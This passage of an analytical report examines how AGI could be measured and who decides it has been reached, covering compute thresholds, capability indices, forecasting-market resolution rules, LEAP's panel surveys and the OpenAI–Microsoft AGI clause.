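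Separate scores for each field are a better guide. Epoch AI warns that specialized models can get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field, and it publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Lee gives Astra 170 for mathematics, a record at the time, but 164 for software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. The cybersecurity index includes tests that the general index leaves out, so it can detect hacking ability that the general index would miss. A safety rule should therefore compare models on each dangerous ability separately, as the EU's Code of Practice does when a company uses an older model as a reference.

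### Training compute as a stand-in

Training compute avoids many of these problems because it is a single number that a company can estimate before training starts, and nobody has to agree on which tests to use or how to weight them. It also had a reasonable scientific basis. Hobbhahn and colleagues cite research in which each tenfold increase in compute brought a similar gain in general benchmark performance.

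That relationship is much more reliable when the training methods stay the same. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out that better data can make a model more capable without adding any operations. Better algorithms do the same. Suppose such improvements halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year. If GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, a developer could match it with fewer than the EU's threshold of 10^25 after just over a year, and with about 2.6 × 10^24 after three years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, uses capability scores to estimate how fast training methods are actually improving.

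The number of parameters has also become a poor guide. The programmer Willison (2026) noted in August that Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, one point below a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion, about 63 times as many. The difference in compute is probably smaller, because many very large models use only some of their parameters for each word. Even so, a rule based on parameter count would have placed these two models far apart despite their similar scores.

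A reasoning model can also do better by working longer on each question, which takes more computation at the time of use but adds nothing to its training compute. Astra's "low" and "max" settings use the same trained model, but "max" costs about four times as much per task and scores higher on the Intelligence Index.

Compute remains useful for deciding which models to test, since a regulator can't run every benchmark on every new model. A large training run strongly suggests a capable model, and regulators can demand compute figures that companies don't publish. But a small run is no longer good evidence that a model is weak, so regulators also need a way to identify small models that do unusually well on tests.

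## Who decides that the bar has been reached?

Even when everyone agrees on the test results, someone has to decide whether they amount to AGI. Forecasting questions and contracts have given that job to question writers, companies, a philosopher and panels of experts.

### A demonstration, a statement or a committee

Barnett's Metaculus question on general AI, the one with the model car and the two-hour Turing test, can be settled in three ways, whichever comes first. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets all the criteria, its developers can make a "confident credible statement" that it does, or a committee can decide by majority vote. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies these rules.

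People still have to judge whether a demonstration succeeded. Metaculus' administrators decide whether the Turing test was well designed, and someone must decide whether the robot assembled the car "satisfactorily" and whether a different model kit counts as equivalent. Only the two benchmark scores are hard to dispute.

A statement by the developers would be quicker, but it has to be about the four criteria, which include building a model Ferrari. Greg Brockman wasn't claiming that GPT-6 Astra could do that when he said "I think we're there" about it. If a company did claim that its system met all four criteria, it wouldn't have to publish any evidence, so the outcome would depend on whether Metaculus found the company credible.

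The committee is a sensible fallback for a system that obviously qualifies but that nobody has tested. It consists of Barnett and two AI experts he chooses in good faith, so he needs only one of his appointees to agree with him. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) has a closing date of December 24, 2199, but its rules name no successor to Barnett.

Question writers can disappear much sooner than that. The creator of Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at or claim to have AGI by 2025 end?* deleted their account, and a trader then asked how to reach whoever would now settle the market and how literally that person would read its criteria.

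### Waiting for a company to say so

Some forecasting questions are resolved by a developer's announcement rather than by tests. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release. The question drew 121 forecasters and resolved as No. Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* also resolved as No. Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* closed as No on August 8, 2025, the day after the model came out.

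The Manifold market's description includes a definition of AGI, but the result depended only on official communications, including "statements from key executives". The market would have resolved as NO if GPT-5 had met the definition and OpenAI had stayed quiet, and as YES if an executive had called a much weaker model AGI.

Executives' remarks can also be hard to classify. At the GPT-5 launch, Sam Altman called it "clearly a model that is generally intelligent", according to Windows Central. He then said it still lacked something important by most people's definition of AGI, such as the ability to keep learning after release. A trader who heard only the first remark might have expected the question to resolve YES.

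The same criteria would have caused a dispute over Astra. Brockman is a key executive, but Information Age quotes him as saying only that people "might" look back on Astra as the first AGI, and Altman had just said that OpenAI hadn't quite reached AGI. The market's rules don't cover disagreements between executives.

In the market on hints of AGI, one trader thought executives might hint at AGI to escape a contract, and complained that the market could then resolve as YES even if most people agreed that OpenAI hadn't built it. Another commenter predicted that OpenAI wouldn't claim AGI until it had finished changing its corporate structure. These are good reasons to expect or doubt an announcement, but they are unrelated to the model's abilities.

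### One philosopher's word

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months on questions about catastrophic risks. For one question, the sole judge of whether AGI existed was Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. Participants estimated the probability that he would affirm that AGI exists by a given year.

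*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) compares these answers with the answers to two other questions. The table gives the superforecasters' medians.

| Question | What settles it | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When will "advanced AI" exist? | Four tests, including a two-hour Turing test and Montezuma's Revenge | 2060 |
| Will Bostrom affirm that AGI exists? | Bostrom's opinion | 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 |
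| Will AGI exist by 2070? | Nothing (asked in a survey after the tournament) | 13% |

A straight line between the 2050 and 2100 figures gives about a 42 percent chance that Bostrom affirms AGI by 2070, three times the direct forecast. Much of the difference may come from the definition, since the later survey required AI that could cheaply replace all human labor or transform the world as profoundly, and Bostrom might accept a much less capable system. Its respondents were also offered no reward for accuracy, and they included 78 superforecasters, compared with about 30 for the question about Bostrom.

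People gave inconsistent answers even when the questions didn't involve a judge. In the same survey, about 26 percent of superforecasters gave AGI at least even odds by 2070, but 38 percent agreed that it would arise within 50 years (by the end of 2072).

A single judge can consider evidence that no list of tests anticipated, and can decide without a vote. But forecasters then have to predict one person's standards as well as the technology. The spread of estimates among the five AI specialists who answered roughly tripled during the tournament, so naming a judge didn't bring their estimates closer together, though five people are too few to show much. Bostrom, the judge, was born in 1973, so a question that runs to 2100 also needs a rule for replacing him.

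The organizers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward good forecasts either, so for long-run questions they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. To score well on the Bostrom question, a forecaster had to guess what the other forecasters thought Bostrom would think.

### Forecasting a panel's vote

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert survey, leaves the decision on AGI to a majority of its own panel. That is less eccentric than relying on one person, but a forecast of the panel's vote is still different from a forecast of AGI. Let p be the probability that AGI exists by some date, a the chance that the majority recognizes it if it does, and b the chance that the majority wrongly announces it if it doesn't. Then:

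P(panel says yes) = pa + (1 − p)b

Suppose a panel has a 90 percent chance of announcing AGI if it has been reached and a 10 percent chance if it hasn't. Someone who gives AGI a 5 percent chance should then give the announcement a 14 percent chance, most of it from false alarms. Someone who gives AGI a 90 percent chance should give the announcement only 82 percent. Because the panel can err, forecasts of its announcement should be closer to 50 percent than confident forecasts of AGI itself.

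In November 2025, a different LEAP question started a dispute about how to report such forecasts. LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of its panelists would choose each one at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23 percent, and the institute reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

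In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. A forecast that Joe Biden will win 55 percent of the vote doesn't mean he has a 55 percent chance of winning. Bouchard also imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that an Icelandic volcano has erupted. The true share will be close to 0 or 100, so someone who thinks an eruption is slightly more likely than not might answer 100.

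Experts with the same beliefs can give different answers to LEAP's question. Suppose an expert sees a 25 percent chance of rapid progress, and expects 80 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10 percent if it doesn't. The expert could answer 10 percent, the most likely vote share, or 27.5 percent, the probability-weighted average of the two vote shares. An expert who misread the question as asking for the probability of rapid progress would answer 25 percent.

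A LEAP report author replied that the question used "intersubjective resolution", which treats a group's later opinion as the fact. This lets researchers reward accurate forecasts on matters that no measurement can settle. It can work well for the volcano, because if the volcanologists are sure to be unanimous and correct, the average vote share over all possible futures equals the probability of an eruption. It works much less well for AI progress, because the panel is unlikely to be unanimous. The author mentioned that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, which Bouchard considered close to AGI.

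By December 2, 2025, the institute had corrected the report and its public announcement to say that the average expert expected 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The author had also agreed to make clear that panelists would choose the best match of three scenarios, since someone who found them all too fast would still have to pick one. Bouchard worried that the ambitious "slow" scenario, which included household robots that can load a dishwasher, might push answers upward, but the author largely defended the design.

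The correction was right, but we can't tell from it which question the respondents thought they were answering. LEAP's 2026 AGI question is clearer because it asks directly about the chance of a majority. The experts' median for that question was 2050.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For almost seven years, a commercial agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft also depended on whether AGI had been declared. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through the companies' statements. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". According to Huxiu, Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI. The clause was meant to stop one company from owning AGI, which OpenAI had promised would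 benefit everyone.

OpenAI was seeking release from the license, and it alone could decide whether it had earned that release (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's charter defined AGI only loosely, so Microsoft had little protection against an early declaration.

In December 2024, The Information reported that under a 2023 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Huxiu describes this profit test as a second trigger alongside the board's declaration, but in the report that Willison quotes, it is the definition of AGI. The companies never published the agreement, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

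A profit test measures a company's earnings rather than how much work its system can do. It seems easier to check than "most economically valuable work" because accountants can measure profit. But a company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product with no serious competitors, while one that built a general system might earn little if three rivals sold the same thing. The bar also came from OpenAI's financing, so if the investors had negotiated half the maximum return, the same technology would have needed half the profit to count as AGI. Because the test concerned the ability to generate profits, someone would still have had to judge a forecast of earnings.

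In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft transferred the job of verifying any declaration of AGI to an independent expert panel (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI.

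These terms gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration. Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI, so for every dollar of revenue share it lost, it would have recovered at most about 27 cents through the value of its stake.

The panel was a clear improvement on letting OpenAI decide alone. But the announcement didn't name its members or specify who would appoint them, what standard they would apply or how long they could take. Press reports could also change the public definition. Fortune described OpenAI's AGI as matching or beating a person at most valuable cognitive tasks, while the charter requires outperforming humans at most valuable work of any kind. Failure at physical work such as plumbing would therefore count against a system only under the charter's definition.

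Under the same agreement, Microsoft's models would be subject to limits on training compute if it used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before a declaration. The companies could check compliance with these limits without agreeing on what AGI was.

Meanwhile, the chief executives were dismissing the term in public. The Decoder reports that Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and that Microsoft's Satya Nadella objected in February to companies awarding themselves an AGI milestone. Nadella's objection fits Microsoft's position in the contract, but it may also have been his sincere view.

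Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement, which Microsoft published on February 27, 2026, that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it remained the same. Two months later, they replaced the AGI trigger with dates. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that Microsoft's license would run through 2032 and no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's revenue payments would continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention the panel.

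The companies haven't explained why they dropped the trigger. Aguilera Briones warns against assuming that they found it unworkable, and they may simply have wanted predictable payments. Even so, two companies with money at stake, good lawyers and more access to the models than anyone else tried a self-declared verdict, reportedly a profit figure, and then a panel before settling on fixed dates.

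Removing the money also changed what an announcement of AGI meant. When a reporter asked in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI with Astra, Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a mission concept, according to Huxiu. Before April, his "Welcome to the AGI era" could have led to a dispute over whether OpenAI had just declared AGI, but by September he could say it without affecting Microsoft's rights. The change gave OpenAI one less motive to make a false claim, but also less reason to avoid a careless one.

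### Auditing the definition and its judge

In June 2026, Aguilera Briones proposed a framework called DAF-AGI for deciding whether a definition is fit to settle public claims about AGI. It rates a definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

- whether competent people could apply it as a test and agree on the result;
- whether it requires breadth that nobody can redefine after seeing a system's results;
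- whether it says if the system must act autonomously;
- whether it specifies the standard or comparison group;
- whether its meaning stays stable over time.

The framework has no total score, because a total would hide the disagreements it is supposed to reveal. Aguilera Briones applied it to one common informal claim and four published approaches.

| Definition | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear standard | Stable |
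| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better than people at many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| *A Definition of AGI* | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| ARC-AGI | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

ARC-AGI gets only "partial" for stability because scores on its first and second versions aren't comparable, even though its makers announced and justified the change. *A Definition of AGI* gets "high" for its standard, which seems generous because its total score still has no human baseline.

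Aguilera Briones then tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 could support the claim only under the first definition in the table, and only if people accepted the chosen tasks as broad enough. The claim sounds stronger than it is because "well-educated adult" suggests the full range of abilities in *A Definition of AGI*, while "many tasks" lets the claimant leave out tasks that a system fails.

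A separate audit records who wrote a definition, what interests they have and who can revise it. It also records who certifies the result and whether anyone can check or appeal it. A company that chooses the benchmark and announces that it has passed is both author and certifier, which Aguilera Briones treats as a risk to the fairness of the process.

In 2025, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described a plan to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Decoder, they will "define what that means" when the time comes. If a company writes the definition after seeing the system, outsiders learn little from hearing that it succeeded.

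The framework has had no independent test. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the scoring rules and did the scoring, and acknowledges that other people might give different ratings. Aguilera Briones also discloses a professional interest in the framework, which supports a wider research program on how countries can avoid depending on foreign AI standards. Until the framework is tested, its list of questions is more useful than its ratings. Two teams could test it by scoring the same definitions separately and comparing their tables.

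### What a panel would need

It is hard to find judges who are both independent and expert. Huxiu observes that the companies setting the standards for AGI are also the ones being judged by them, but that these companies are the best qualified to describe what they are building. Commercial arbitration offers a partial solution, in which each side appoints one panel member and those two choose a third. Because OpenAI and Microsoft had opposed interests, this would have suited them better than Barnett's committee, in which one person chooses the other two. It would work less well for a public claim, because the people affected would have no say in choosing the panel.

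Adding experts to a panel makes its verdict more reliable only if they all use the same definition of AGI. If each expert has a 70 percent chance of being right and they judge independently, a majority of three is right 78 percent of the time and a majority of 11 is right 92 percent of the time. But if six of the 11 think AGI requires a robot body and five don't, the vote only measures how many experts hold each view. More members won't resolve that disagreement, so the panel needs a written definition before it meets.

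A market that resolves on a company's announcement can close within a day. A serious panel might need months to test a model's memory or its ability to complete long projects, and the company may have released a stronger model by then. The panel could publish a provisional verdict first, but the market shouldn't pay out on it, because a payment is harder to reverse than a verdict.

Secrecy is the hardest problem when the company has not released the system. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft's research rights covered models that OpenAI intended only for internal use, so Microsoft might have been able to challenge a claim about one of them, but the public had no such access. A panel that examined an unreleased model would have to keep many details confidential, leaving readers of its verdict in much the same position as developers facing the classified US benchmark. The panel could still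 publish its members' names and financial interests, its definition, the types of tests it ran and how each member voted, without revealing how the model works.
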